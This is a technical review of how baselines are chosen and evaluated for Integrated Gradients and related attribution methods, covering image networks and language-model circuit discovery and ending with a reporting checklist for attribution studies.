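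Stefanowski (2026), in *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data*, warns that explanation methods designed for a fixed model and dataset can give outdated or misleading results when either changes. Stefanowski's group has tracked how typical examples move over time, and how the smallest changes needed to reverse a model's decisions differ before and after a shift. These methods helped locate drift and identify the features involved. But Stefanowski concludes that existing measures are applied to explanations at single points in time, and that researchers still lack good ways to evaluate how explanations change.

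None of these studies compares fixed and updated baselines for Integrated Gradients on a stream of changing data. Mamalakis and colleagues come closest, but they explained a prediction for only one map, using a network trained on data from the whole period. Higgs and colleagues used a system whose equations never change, and they note that climate change adds the problem of data drift in larger models. It is therefore unknown how quickly a baseline goes out of date in a real high-dimensional system, or how often updating it would change the top-ranked features.

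## What serves as a baseline inside a language model?

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It looks up a learned list of numbers for each token, called an embedding, and passes these lists through a series of layers. Each layer computes new numbers, called activations, from those of the layers before it. The model then outputs a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A higher logit means the model treats that token as more likely to come next.

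Integrated Gradients can divide one of these logits among the tokens of the prompt or among the activations inside the model. Neither has an obvious baseline. Words are discrete, so the path has to run between their embeddings, and activations have no equivalent of the black image.

### Attribution to the tokens of a prompt

To explain a logit in terms of tokens, the user runs Integrated Gradients on the embeddings and adds up the attributions for the components of each token's embedding. The 2017 paper used an all-zeros embedding as the baseline, on the reasoning that unimportant words have short vectors.

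Most of today's models are trained to predict the next token of ordinary text. Every position in their training text holds a real token, so an all-zeros embedding never occurs. Padding tokens, which fill short texts up to a common length, have no content, but software normally hides them from the rest of the model, so the model doesn't learn to process them either. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, therefore count both as off-distribution inputs for next-token models.

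The zero baseline can also cause a numerical problem. Llama 3 and similar models divide each vector by its root mean square before passing it to a layer, after adding a small constant to avoid dividing by zero. This removes most of the information about the vector's length, but only the length changes along the path from the zero embedding to the token's embedding. If the token's embedding has a root mean square of 1 and the constant, added under the square root, is 0.00001, the normalised vector reaches 95% of its final size after 1% of the path. A sum over 100 evenly spaced points would then capture only about 11% of the normalised vector's change. Smaller embeddings make the rise more gradual. The normalisation also weakens the original argument for zero, since the layers receive almost the same input from a short vector as from a long one.

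### A token that means "no information here"

Guide Labs, the company where Madsen and colleagues work, trained its model Steerling-8B so that it would have a baseline for tokens. For each block of training text, the training program draws a masking rate between 0 and 1 and uses it as the probability of replacing each token with a special mask token. The model has to predict the missing tokens from the others. Because the mask token appears often in training and doesn't indicate which token it replaced, its embedding comes to mean "no information at this position".

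Madsen and colleagues use this embedding as the baseline. Write Tᵢ for the embedding of token i, T_mask for the mask embedding and ℓ for the logit being explained. With S steps, the token's attribution is

(1/S) × Σₛ (Tᵢ − T_mask) · ∇ℓ, with the gradient taken at T_mask + (s/S)(Tᵢ − T_mask) and s running from 1 to S

With a mask baseline, the model was trained on the states at the two ends of the path but not on those in between, although the whole path has been described as a series of trained states. In training, a token is either present or masked, so the model never receives an embedding that is 40% "Paris" and 60% mask. The mask baseline gives the starting point a learned meaning, but it doesn't make the intermediate points realistic.

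The number of tokens that move at once also matters. If only one token moves, completeness makes its attribution equal to the logit for the full prompt minus the logit with that token masked. Running the model once more with the token masked gives the same number without gradients. Integrated Gradients adds information only if all the tokens move together, and then the baseline is a fully masked prompt. Such prompts are rare in training because each block has its own masking rate. For example, a block of 31 tokens is fully masked with probability ∫₀¹ t³¹ dt = 1/32, so four such blocks in a row are all fully masked about once in a million.

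The main drawback is that someone has to train the model this way. Steerling-8B's average benchmark score is within about 10% of the scores of similar-sized models whose developers used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. The mask baseline doesn't work for an existing next-token model. Fine-tuning the model on masked text, as Madsen did in earlier work, would make the baseline usable, but the explanation would then describe the fine-tuned model rather than the original.

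### A second prompt as the baseline

Researchers studying language models' internals often look for a circuit, a small set of components that together produce a behaviour. The components are usually attention heads, which move information between positions, and MLP blocks, which process each position separately. The baseline usually comes from a counterfactual prompt, one that differs from the original in one relevant respect.

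The most direct method is activation patching:

1. Run the model on the original prompt and record the output.
2. Run it on the counterfactual prompt and record every component's activation.
3. Run the original prompt again, but give one component its activation from the counterfactual run, and measure how the output changes.

Patching takes a separate run for each component or connection between components, and even GPT-2 small, a model from 2019, has 32,491 connections. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once by multiplying each activation's change between the prompts by the gradient of the output with respect to that activation.

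Zhang and Wang (2026) analyse the error of this estimate in *When Attribution Patching Lies*. For a single activation that changes by δ, the error is about ½M″δ², where M″ is the second derivative of the output measure. Halving the change halves the estimated effect but cuts the error to a quarter, so the estimate is relatively more accurate when counterfactual prompts stay close to the original. Zhang and Wang trace most of the error to nonlinearities in the layers after the component. To correct the estimate, they compute the squared term directly, which takes one more backward pass. They consider Integrated Gradients accurate but compute-intensive, as it took about 25 GPU-days per task in their tests on models with 8 billion or more parameters.

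Edge attribution patching with Integrated Gradients, or EAP-IG, takes less computation because it scores all the connections together. It replaces the single gradient with an average along the path from the counterfactual prompt x′ to the original prompt x. If aₑ is the activation that connection e carries and M is the output measure, the score is

(aₑ(x) − aₑ(x′)) × (1/m) × Σₖ ∂M/∂aₑ, with the gradient taken at x′ + (k/m)(x − x′)

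If the connection carries several numbers, the method adds up their scores.

One test of grammatical agreement pairs the original prompt "The parents" with the counterfactual prompt "The parent". Suppose M, the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is", is 3 for the original and −2 for the counterfactual, a difference of 5. An activation of 1.2 in the original run and 0.2 in the counterfactual run, with an average gradient of 1.5, gets a score of (1.2 − 0.2) × 1.5 = 1.5. An activation of 4 in both runs gets zero, even if the model couldn't produce a verb without it. With this baseline, absence means only that the subject isn't plural, so the explanation leaves out everything the prompts share, including the word "The".

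Both ends of this path are ordinary text, so the counterfactual prompt avoids the main objection to zero embeddings. The blends between "parent" and "parents" still don't correspond to any word.

### Why good pairs are hard to find

When a task follows a template, a program can generate thousands of prompt pairs by swapping singular and plural nouns, or the names in a story. The two prompts in each pair also line up token by token, which is necessary because the formula subtracts one from the other position by position.

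Natural text rarely offers such a switch. When a model refuses a long request, there may be no single word that could be changed to make it comply, and a rewritten request will probably have a different length. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) add in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that researchers often have no hypothesis about a behaviour that they could use to build a pair.

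Behaviour with several steps is harder still, because each possible pair isolates a different step. One of the questions Arora and colleagues studied asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas. To answer it, a model might first identify Texas and then recall Austin. A user could change the question in several ways:

| Change to the question | New answer | What the comparison can explain |
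| --- | --- | --- |
| "Dallas" to "Houston" | Austin | Nothing, since the answer stays the same |
| "Dallas" to "Oakland" | Sacramento | The city, the state and the capital all at once |
| "capital" to "nickname" | The Lone Star State | The choice of property, but not the step from Dallas to Texas |

In the last row, any activation that represents Texas equally strongly in both runs gets an attribution of zero, even though both answers depend on it.

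For this question, Arora and colleagues scored each neuron against an activation of zero instead of a counterfactual prompt. They found 257 neurons with high scores and picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions, which fell into six groups. When they suppressed the "Texas" group, the model named the capital of a different state. This is direct evidence that the neurons represent the intermediate step. A pair of prompts that kept Texas constant would probably have missed them.

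*Beyond Patching* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) argues for doing without pairs, because they take a lot of work to design and the design influences the circuit without this being obvious. Its method collects gradients for many paraphrases of the same prompts, finds the directions these gradients have in common and ranks components by how much they contribute to those directions. On twelve tasks in two small models, it did about as well as EAP-IG and related methods, or better. The method needs no baseline, but its scores no longer divide a difference in output among the components. The evaluation also still used corrupted activations, so the tests covered only tasks for which someone could build a counterfactual.

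### Averages that don't fit together across layers

A user without a suitable pair might use each activation's average over a dataset as its baseline. However, Apollo Research points out that a layer's average activation is generally not what the layer would compute from the previous layer's average activation.

Suppose an activation x is −1 for half of the prompts and 1 for the other half, and the next layer computes y = ReLU(x). The average of x is 0, and ReLU(0) = 0. But y is 0 for half of the prompts and 1 for the rest, so its average is 0.5. For a prompt with x = 1, the two layers give different accounts of the same output:

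| Where the user sets the mean baseline | y at the baseline | Total to divide |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At x | 0 | 1 |
| At y | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The attributions are complete within each layer, but their totals differ between layers, so the user can't trace credit from one layer to the next without losing or gaining some. The house-price model had the same gap between an average input and an average output, because the average house didn't have the average price, but a language model can add a new gap at every layer.

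A baseline of zero doesn't always solve this. The sigmoid function, which some networks apply to their activations, returns 0.5 for an input of zero, so zero in one layer doesn't produce zero in the next. Bias terms raise the same difficulty. Apollo's researchers ask whether a bias should also have a baseline of zero if the user treats it as another activation.

A counterfactual prompt avoids the mismatch because all its activations come from one run of the model, so each layer's baseline is exactly what the model computes from the previous layer's baseline. Averaging the attributions over many baseline prompts, as Expected Gradients does, preserves this consistency between layers. In the example, the baseline run with x = −1 gives a total of 1 and the run with x = 1 gives a total of 0, so the average is 0.5 at both layers. The mismatch therefore comes from averaging the activations before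 computing the attributions.

### Three ways to apply the method to internal components

Even with a fixed baseline prompt, the user has to decide how an activation gets from its baseline value to its original value. Arora and colleagues describe three versions of Integrated Gradients for internal components. Their differences show up in two small examples. As s moves from 0 to 1 along the path between the prompts, suppose that the output is M = a² with a = s², or that it is M = ab with a = b = s. In both cases M rises from 0 to 1:

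| Version | How it works | Score of a when M = a² | Scores of a and b when M = ab |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conductance | Blends the prompts and multiplies the gradient at each step by the activation's movement in that step | 1 | ½ and ½ |
| IG-inputs, used in EAP-IG | Blends the prompts, averages the gradient and multiplies it by the activation's total movement | ⅔ | ½ and ½ |
| IG-activations | Moves only the activation, in equal steps, while everything else stays at its value for the original prompt | 1 | 1 and 1 |

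Only conductance divides the total correctly in both examples. IG-inputs gives wrong attributions when an activation changes at an uneven rate, and IG-activations counts the joint effect of a and b twice. Arora and colleagues call conductance "arguably the most principled" of the three, but note that recent benchmarks don't use it.

The difference can change a ranking. Let M = a² + 0.8b, with a = s² and b = s. Patching a changes the output by 1 and patching b changes it by 0.8, but IG-inputs scores a at 0.67 and b at 0.8. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, proved that conductance always ranks the parts of such a sum correctly, while IG-inputs can misrank them. They then built a version of edge attribution patching that uses conductance and tested it on four models and three templated tasks. Across several samples of 1,000 prompts from the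 same task, its circuits overlapped at least as much as those from EAP-IG, and often more.

### What the neuron-basis study found

Arora and colleagues tested whether individual neurons are good units for circuits. Many researchers had doubted this and instead used sparse autoencoders, additional networks that rewrite activations as combinations of a few learned features. The study used Llama 3.1 8B and four templates for grammatical agreement, such as "The secretaries near the cars". For each template, it used 300 prompt pairs to select a circuit and 40 to test it.

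In one test, Arora and colleagues kept the circuit and set everything else to its average activation, to measure how much of the model's preference for the right verb remained. In another, they set the circuit to its average activation, which should remove the preference. With IG-activations and paired prompts, circuits of MLP neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP block outputs, and nearly as small as circuits of sparse autoencoder features.

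Relevance patching (RelP) closed most of the remaining gap. It computes one gradient on a simplified copy of the model, in which fixed multipliers replace the nonlinear steps. With RelP, about 200 neurons were enough for almost perfect scores on both tests. RelP does not use the path between the prompts, but it still multiplies the gradient by the difference between two activations so, like Integrated Gradients, it needs a baseline.

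The researchers then repeated the selection without counterfactual prompts, using zero as the baseline for every activation. MLP neurons still gave the smallest circuits among the model's own units, and RelP still did better than Integrated Gradients. These main findings also held when the researchers judged the selection using zero ablation, which sets the removed neurons to zero instead of to their averages. The experiment still used a counterfactual answer, because it compared the right verb with the wrong one.

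A baseline of zero is easier to justify for a neuron than for an embedding, because zero can mean that the neuron isn't firing. But setting thousands of neurons to zero at once can still put the model in a state that no text would produce.

These experiments compare kinds of units and methods of scoring them. For a comparison of baselines, the better evidence is the study's run on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, a public test of circuit-finding methods. The scores measure the average gap between the circuit's behaviour and the full model's. Lower is better, and random selection scores 0.74:

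| Method and baseline | Names in a story | Arithmetic | Multiple choice | Easy science questions | Hard science questions | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single gradient, mean activation | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Single gradient, counterfactual prompt | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| IG-inputs, counterfactual prompt | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
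| IG-activations, counterfactual prompt | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.16 |
| RelP, counterfactual prompt | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.08 |

With a single gradient, the counterfactual prompt worked better as a baseline than the mean on every task. However, the benchmark also fills the excluded parts of the model with activations from a counterfactual prompt, which favours scores that use the same replacement. Averaging gradients along a path was no better overall than using a single gradient. All the methods did much better on names and arithmetic, where templates supply clean pairs, than on science questions.

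### How much do the prompts change the circuit?

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much EAP-IG circuits change when the prompts do. They used GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 with a billion parameters. They measured overlap with the Jaccard index, here the connections in both circuits divided by those in either. Five combinations of model and task went through all three kinds of change, and the average overlaps for these five are:

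| Change to the prompts | Average overlap between circuits |
| --- | --- |
| Resampling the same examples with replacement | 0.43 |
| Drawing new datasets of the same kind | 0.75 |
| Paraphrasing the prompts | 0.80 |

Rewording the prompts therefore changed the circuits less than resampling the examples did. The low overlap under resampling is partly a sign of poor circuits, since circuits that hardly reproduce the behaviour are unlikely to overlap. On the task with names in a story, for instance, the resampled circuits for the instruction-tuned Llama model disagreed with the full model on an average of 69% of the prompts, compared with 22% for new datasets and 18% for paraphrases.

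Better approximations wouldn't remove all of the variation, because a connection's importance depends on the prompt pair. Méloux and colleagues also measured the exact effect of patching each connection in GPT-2 small, one prompt pair at a time. The standard deviation across pairs was often about half the mean effect. With attribution patching based on a single gradient, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

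They changed the baseline itself in two ways. In GPT-2 small, they replaced the counterfactual prompt with the original prompt plus random noise in its embeddings. The circuits changed with the amount of noise, and their overlap varied most at an amplitude of about 0.2. In the instruction-tuned Llama model, they compared counterfactual activations with mean activations. On a task about years, the circuit had 16 connections with the counterfactual baseline and 28 with the mean baseline. The reported overlap of 0.571 equals 16/28, so the larger circuit must contain all of the smaller one. For grammatical agreement, the circuits had 25 and 24 connections and differed in only one. On these two tasks, changing the baseline mostly added or removed marginal connections.

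The scoring method can matter more. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) ran EAP-IG and RelP on six tasks and five models. The two methods' circuits for the same task overlapped by 0.23 on average, while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56. In the climate experiment, by contrast, two attribution methods gave almost identical maps whenever they shared a baseline.

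Results from Wu and colleagues suggest that rewording a prompt can change the circuit more than the figures for paraphrases indicate. They identified a circuit separately for each of 1,000 prompts that tested the same grammatical rule in different templates. In GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between them. Méloux and colleagues averaged the scores over whole datasets before selecting a circuit, which can hide such differences, and their paraphrases may also have changed the prompts less.

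If templates use different circuits, averaging over a mixture of templates describes a computation the model never quite performs, and pairs from one template may be weak evidence about another. In one case, a circuit promoted plural verbs in one prompt, but when Wu and colleagues patched it in another prompt, the model shifted towards singular verbs.

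## How can one test whether one baseline is better than another?

Several of the comparisons so far, such as the circuit benchmark for language models, came with a warning that the test favoured one of the baselines. This bias is hard to avoid because nobody knows the correct attributions for a real network.

Completeness can't settle the matter, because it holds for every baseline, including the four in the product example that gave contradictory attributions.

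### Maps that look right

The quickest test is to look at an attribution map and see whether it highlights the object. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* shows how this test can mislead, using an altered version of the MNIST digits. The top left corner of each image has an intensity of 255 × y/9 for the digit y, so the corner alone identifies the digit. It is black for a 0, dark grey for a 3 and white for a 9. A network trained on these images was more than 99% accurate.

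The article compares two maps for this network. One comes from an edge detector with some smoothing, which doesn't use the network at all but looks like a sensible explanation because it outlines the digit. The other comes from Expected Gradients, with the training data as the reference distribution, and highlights the corner. Removing the corner patch from the test images confirmed that the network relied heavily on it, so the sensible-looking map was wrong. Scores for how well a map overlaps with the object, such as the one Tran and colleagues used, can also favor a map that looks sensible but is wrong.

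Altered data of this kind can also reveal a bad baseline, because the developer knows part of what the attributions should show. The corner is black in an image of a 0, so Integrated Gradients with a black baseline gives it zero attribution, however much the network relies on it. Expected Gradients avoids this because it draws its baselines from the training images, about nine in ten of which have a brighter corner.

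Sarpong and Commey recommend a similar procedure for text. The developer plants words in the training data that reveal the label, verifies that the model uses them, and checks whether the attributions rank them near the top. A baseline that passes this test may still do badly on features that nobody planted.

### Ablation tests

For ordinary data, researchers mostly rely on ablation tests. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* ran one on 1,000 photographs that the network had classified correctly. For each baseline, it ranked the pixels by attribution, replaced a growing share of the highest-ranked ones, and recorded the output for the correct class. If replacing the top 10% of pixels lowers the network's confidence in "goldfinch" from 95% to 60%, those pixels presumably mattered. The output should fall faster with a better baseline.

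The test replaced pixels with either the mean or a blurred copy of the photograph, and included a random ranking as a control. The training data and uniform noise baselines did better than most others. The blurred baseline did equally well when the test also replaced pixels by blurring.

A second version of the test replaced a whole box of pixels around the map's centre of mass, because the value of a single missing pixel can largely be inferred from its neighbours. All the baselines then scored about the same, and only slightly better than a random map. The random map did nearly as well because its centre of mass is near the middle of the photograph, where the object usually is.

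One objection to ablation tests is that the altered photographs are off-distribution, so the output may fall because the image has become strange rather than because the missing pixels were important. The article replies that Integrated Gradients also runs the network on unrealistic blends. Anyone who accepts the method therefore can't reject the test on this ground alone, but the reply doesn't show which of the two causes made the output fall.

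Another objection is that the replacement values can decide which baseline wins. Take the earlier linear model with two coefficients of 1 and the input (5, 3). The baseline (0, 0) gives attributions of 5 and 3, while the baseline (4, 0) gives 1 and 3. Suppose the test replaces only the top-ranked feature:

| Baseline | Top-ranked feature | Fall in output with replacements from (0, 0) | Fall in output with replacements from (4, 0) |
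| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (0, 0) | First | 5 | 1 |
| (4, 0) | Second | 3 | 3 |

Each baseline does best when the test replaces features with values from that baseline. In any linear model, replacing feature i with rᵢ lowers the output by wᵢ(xᵢ − rᵢ), which is exactly the feature's attribution with r as the baseline. Real networks aren't linear, but the blurred baseline's good result under blurring fits this pattern. The article raises the question of whether uniform noise would also do better in a test that replaces pixels with uniform noise, but doesn't run the experiment.

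Ablation tests also use only the order of the attributions, as *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* points out. In the linear example, the baseline (6, 6) gives attributions of −1 and −3, so both features lower the output, whereas with the baseline (0, 0) both raise it. The two baselines still get the same score because the first feature ranks higher under each. An ablation test therefore can't settle the dispute about signs that led Morasso and colleagues to look for baselines on the decision boundary.

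### Insertion, deletion and DiffID

Many papers summarise ablation tests in two scores:

- Deletion starts with the full image and removes pixels in order of attribution, highest first. The score is the area under the curve of the network's confidence, and lower is better.
- Insertion starts with a blurred or blank image and restores pixels in the same order. The score is again the area under the curve, but higher is better.

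DiffID is the insertion score minus the deletion score. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* reports an insertion score of 0.256 and a deletion score of 0.097 for Integrated Gradients with a black baseline on the network ResNet18, so the DiffID is 0.159.

The subtraction is meant to cancel the effect of unrealistic images. This works for a random ranking if both tests use the same replacement. An image with a random 30% of its pixels restored is the same kind of image as one with a random 70% removed, so the two areas are equal on average and DiffID is about 0. In tests by Yang and colleagues, random attributions scored almost exactly the same on insertion as on deletion. But a baseline that resembles the replacement tends to do better on both tests, so subtracting one score from the other doesn't remove its advantage.

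### One method, three baselines

The same article, published in May 2026, compares three baselines on 500 ImageNet photographs. It also varies the path. Ordinary Integrated Gradients moves all pixels from baseline to input in step. The spectral method uses singular value decomposition to write the difference between baseline and input as a sum of simple patterns. Its path adds the largest patterns first, which in photographs are usually coarse shapes, and the fine detail last. A third method, Guided Integrated Gradients, moves only the pixels with the smallest gradients at each step. These are the DiffID scores on ResNet18:

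| Method | Black | Mean colour | Blurred input | Highest minus lowest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.156 | 0.272 | 0.304 | 0.147 |
| Guided Integrated Gradients | 0.254 | 0.332 | 0.288 | 0.078 |
| Spectral Integrated Gradients | 0.345 | 0.325 | 0.314 | 0.032 |

Changing the baseline from black to a blurred input nearly doubled the score of ordinary Integrated Gradients, which follows a straight path. It also reduced the spectral path's lead over the straight path from 0.189 to 0.010. In the article's main comparison on the same network, where ordinary Integrated Gradients had a black baseline, Blur Integrated Gradients scored 0.312. Ordinary Integrated Gradients scored almost as high, 0.304, with a blurred baseline, so much of the apparent benefit of a better path may come from the baseline.

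Each method did best with a different baseline, so the results don't support a general ranking of the three baselines. They also don't prove that blurring is the best choice for the straight-line path, because the comparison used only one replacement for missing pixels, and a test that used blurred pixels would favour the blurred baseline.

The small range for the spectral path means that its scores are stable across baselines, but the attributions could still differ. The scores may be stable because pixels can leave the baseline colour and return to it. On a straight line, a pixel that is black in both the baseline and the photograph never changes, so it gets no attribution. On the spectral path, the first few patterns usually give that pixel another value, which later patterns cancel, so it can receive attribution. However, that intermediate value may be one that no photograph contains.

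*Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* tried twelve baselines on two networks and found that constant colours gave results close to those for black, while other kinds of baseline differed more. This may not hold for ordinary Integrated Gradients. The paper's method divides each change in output according to the squared gradients and omits the factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ, which in Integrated Gradients gives zero attribution to any pixel that matches the baseline colour.

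### Tests that retrain the network

A test called RemOve And Retrain, or ROAR, addresses the objection about off-distribution images:

1. Compute attributions for every training and test image.
2. Replace the highest-ranked pixels in all of them.
3. Train a new network on the altered training images and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.

The new network is trained on images that contain the replacement values, so these values are no longer outside its training distribution. If its accuracy is low, the removed pixels must have carried much of the information.

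However, as in the collider study, the new network can learn to use features that the old one ignored. In an example from *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, the old network uses only one of two highly correlated features. When the test removes that feature, the new network learns to use the other one and stays accurate, which makes a correct attribution look wrong.

*Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, 2025) identifies a further problem, which it calls the sign issue. ROAR removes the features with the highest positive attributions and leaves those with negative ones. Suppose stripes are strong evidence for a zebra and weaker evidence for a tiger. In a photograph of a tiger, the stripes may get a negative attribution because they favour "zebra" more. ROAR then removes the stripes from the zebras but leaves them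 on the tigers, so the new network can recognise tigers by their stripes.

This helps explain why, in a result that Cai and colleagues reproduced, the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients all did worse under ROAR than removing pixels at random. Cai and colleagues propose ranking features by the absolute size of their attributions, or keeping the highest-ranked features and removing the rest. They also replace full retraining with briefly training only the network's last layer. With a tenth of the data and a tenth of the training passes, this is about 100 times faster, and it keeps the test closer to the network that the user wanted to explain.

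Integrated Gradients did best of the three methods on all three small image datasets when the test kept the highest-ranked features, but under ROAR it ranged from best on one dataset to worst on another. On ImageNet, methods with an explicit baseline generally did better than those without one for ResNet50. For SwinT, a transformer-based image network, Integrated Gradients did hardly better than a random ranking.

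Cai and colleagues suggest that this failure may occur because most of the path lies where the output is flat, or because the effects of interacting features cancel. They illustrate the cancellation with F = (x₁ − x₂)² at the input (1, 1). With the baseline (0, 0), the two features stay equal along the whole path, so the output never changes and both get zero attribution. A different baseline, such as (1, 0), can reveal the dependence. The output then falls from 1 to 0 along the path, and x₂ gets an attribution of −1.

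The study compares attribution methods, not baselines. It also replaces removed features with the baseline values that Integrated Gradients used, which may have helped that method. Cai and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that attributions have meaning only relative to their baseline.

Their argument makes sense for checking one baseline, but comparing two is a problem whether they share a replacement or not. The test favours the baseline that more closely resembles a shared replacement. If each baseline has its own, the new networks learn from different data, so their accuracies could differ even if the two baselines ranked the pixels identically. For instance, blurred pixels retain more information than black ones.

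### Attribution error

Cui and Fan (2026), in *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation*, reject ablation tests altogether. They compare removing a feature with removing the father from a family. Without him there would be no child, so the test would attribute the child entirely to him and not at all to the mother. They also reject comparisons with human judgement, because a network may have learned something different from what people see.

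In their place they propose the attribution error, which is the gap between the sum of the attributions and the difference in output that the attributions should add up to:

|Σᵢ Aᵢ − (F(x) − F(x′))|, where Aᵢ is the attribution of feature i

Integrated Gradients was applied to the activations at five depths of the network VGG for 5,000 ImageNet photographs. With 256 steps, the average error was between 0.08 and 0.18. A modified version of LayerCAM, a method that uses a single gradient, had errors between 0.87 and 9.28.

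Sundararajan and colleagues proposed this same check for choosing the number of steps, so a badly chosen baseline can pass it too. A baseline identical to the input has zero error after one step, because every attribution is zero. A method that assigned the entire difference in output to one arbitrary pixel would also have zero error.

Cui and Fan used all zeros in every experiment and don't use the error to rank baselines. They think the user may choose any baseline, as long as the explanation covers only the difference from it. Their stronger point is that the 2017 advice to choose a baseline with an output near zero doesn't suit object detectors, which predict the coordinates of a box around each object. A detector outputs a box even for a black image, and a coordinate of zero isn't neutral because it marks the edge of the picture.

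### Testing a baseline on a defined task

The impossibility theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues concerns what attributions reveal about a model's behaviour near the input. It also limits what a better baseline could achieve, because it still applies when the baseline moves from one distant point to another. The theorem covers the practical tasks of finding out whether a model relies on a spurious feature and advising someone how to reverse an unfavourable decision.

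The theorem concerns what a user can infer from the attributions. Sarpong and Commey read it as showing that attribution methods must disagree with one another, which is a different claim, since two methods could agree completely while both were uninformative.

The theorem is a worst-case result, so one baseline may still work better than another for a particular network and task. Bilodeau and colleagues advise running the model repeatedly, which requires first defining the task concretely. For the altered digits, a developer could give each 3 the corner of a 7 and see whether the prediction changes. This tests whether the network relies on the corner, without using any attributions.

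The developer could use the same experiment to compare two baselines by checking which one's attributions for the corner better predict how much the output changes in each image. The result would still favour a baseline whose corner resembles that of a 7, but that is appropriate here because the replacement comes from the developer's question.

Direct tests become impractical when there are too many possible changes to try, such as changes to arbitrary groups of pixels in a photograph. Attributions can then suggest which changes to test.

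### What a user can check and report

Most users won't run experiments of this size, but they can make several cheaper checks.

The first test is to run the model on the baseline and report the output next to the output for the input. An unexpected baseline output may reveal a mistake, such as a baseline of zeros that the preprocessing has turned into an average case. Getting the expected output doesn't prove that the baseline is suitable.

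To judge whether a baseline is realistic, the user can check whether its feature values could occur together, and then plot the network's output along the path from the baseline to the input. If most of the change in output happens at blends of the two that are unlike anything in the data, the attributions depend on how the network responds to unfamiliar inputs.

Agreement across baselines is informative if the baselines differ substantially and all fit the user's question. The comparison should cover individual predictions as well as averages. In Hentschel's house-price experiment, the average importances were nearly identical, but the top feature for individual houses often differed. When two explanations disagree, Sarpong and Commey advise checking that both explain the same output in terms of the same features, and then ruling out approximation error. Any remaining disagreement is a reason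 to report the results for each baseline separately.

Convergence is the easiest property to check. Sarpong and Commey give an example in which 200 steps come within 1% of the result for 2,000 steps. In one experiment, Cui and Fan started with 256 steps and increased this to 2,000 for images whose error exceeded half the difference in output. With random baselines, the user should also repeat the calculation with new samples and report how much the attributions vary.

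Sarpong and Commey's reporting checklist, published in July 2026, has ten items. These bear most directly on the baseline:

| Item | What to report |
| --- | --- |
| R1 | The model and the exact output explained, such as a logit or a probability |
| R2 | What counts as a feature, and whether the map shows signed or absolute values |
| R3 | The baseline, or the reference distribution and the number of samples |
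| R5 | The path and the number of steps |
| R7 | Approximation error, random seeds and variance |
| R8 | Whether the attributions change when the model's weights or training labels are random |
| R9 | At least one measure of faithfulness to the model and one of stability |
| R10 | Known weaknesses of the method that apply to the case |

Whether one explains logits or probabilities can matter as much as the baseline. In *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, the method's DiffID fell by an average of 0.129 when it was applied to logits instead of probabilities.

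R8 is a minimum requirement. Integrated Gradients has passed both kinds of randomisation test, but passing doesn't show that its baseline was good. Failing can also mislead. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* scattered noise over the MNIST digits and varied its intensity by class. The attribution maps of an accurate network then looked like those of an untrained one, even though the accurate network was using the noise.

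The stability measure in R9 needs similar care, because a map that gives every pixel the same attribution is perfectly stable and useless.

Sarpong and Commey's example of a completed checklist uses a blurred baseline and reports an insertion score of 0.74, but it doesn't state which image the insertion test started from. If that image was also blurred, the test favoured the baseline. The checklist doesn't explicitly require the test's starting image or the model's output at the baseline, so users should report both.
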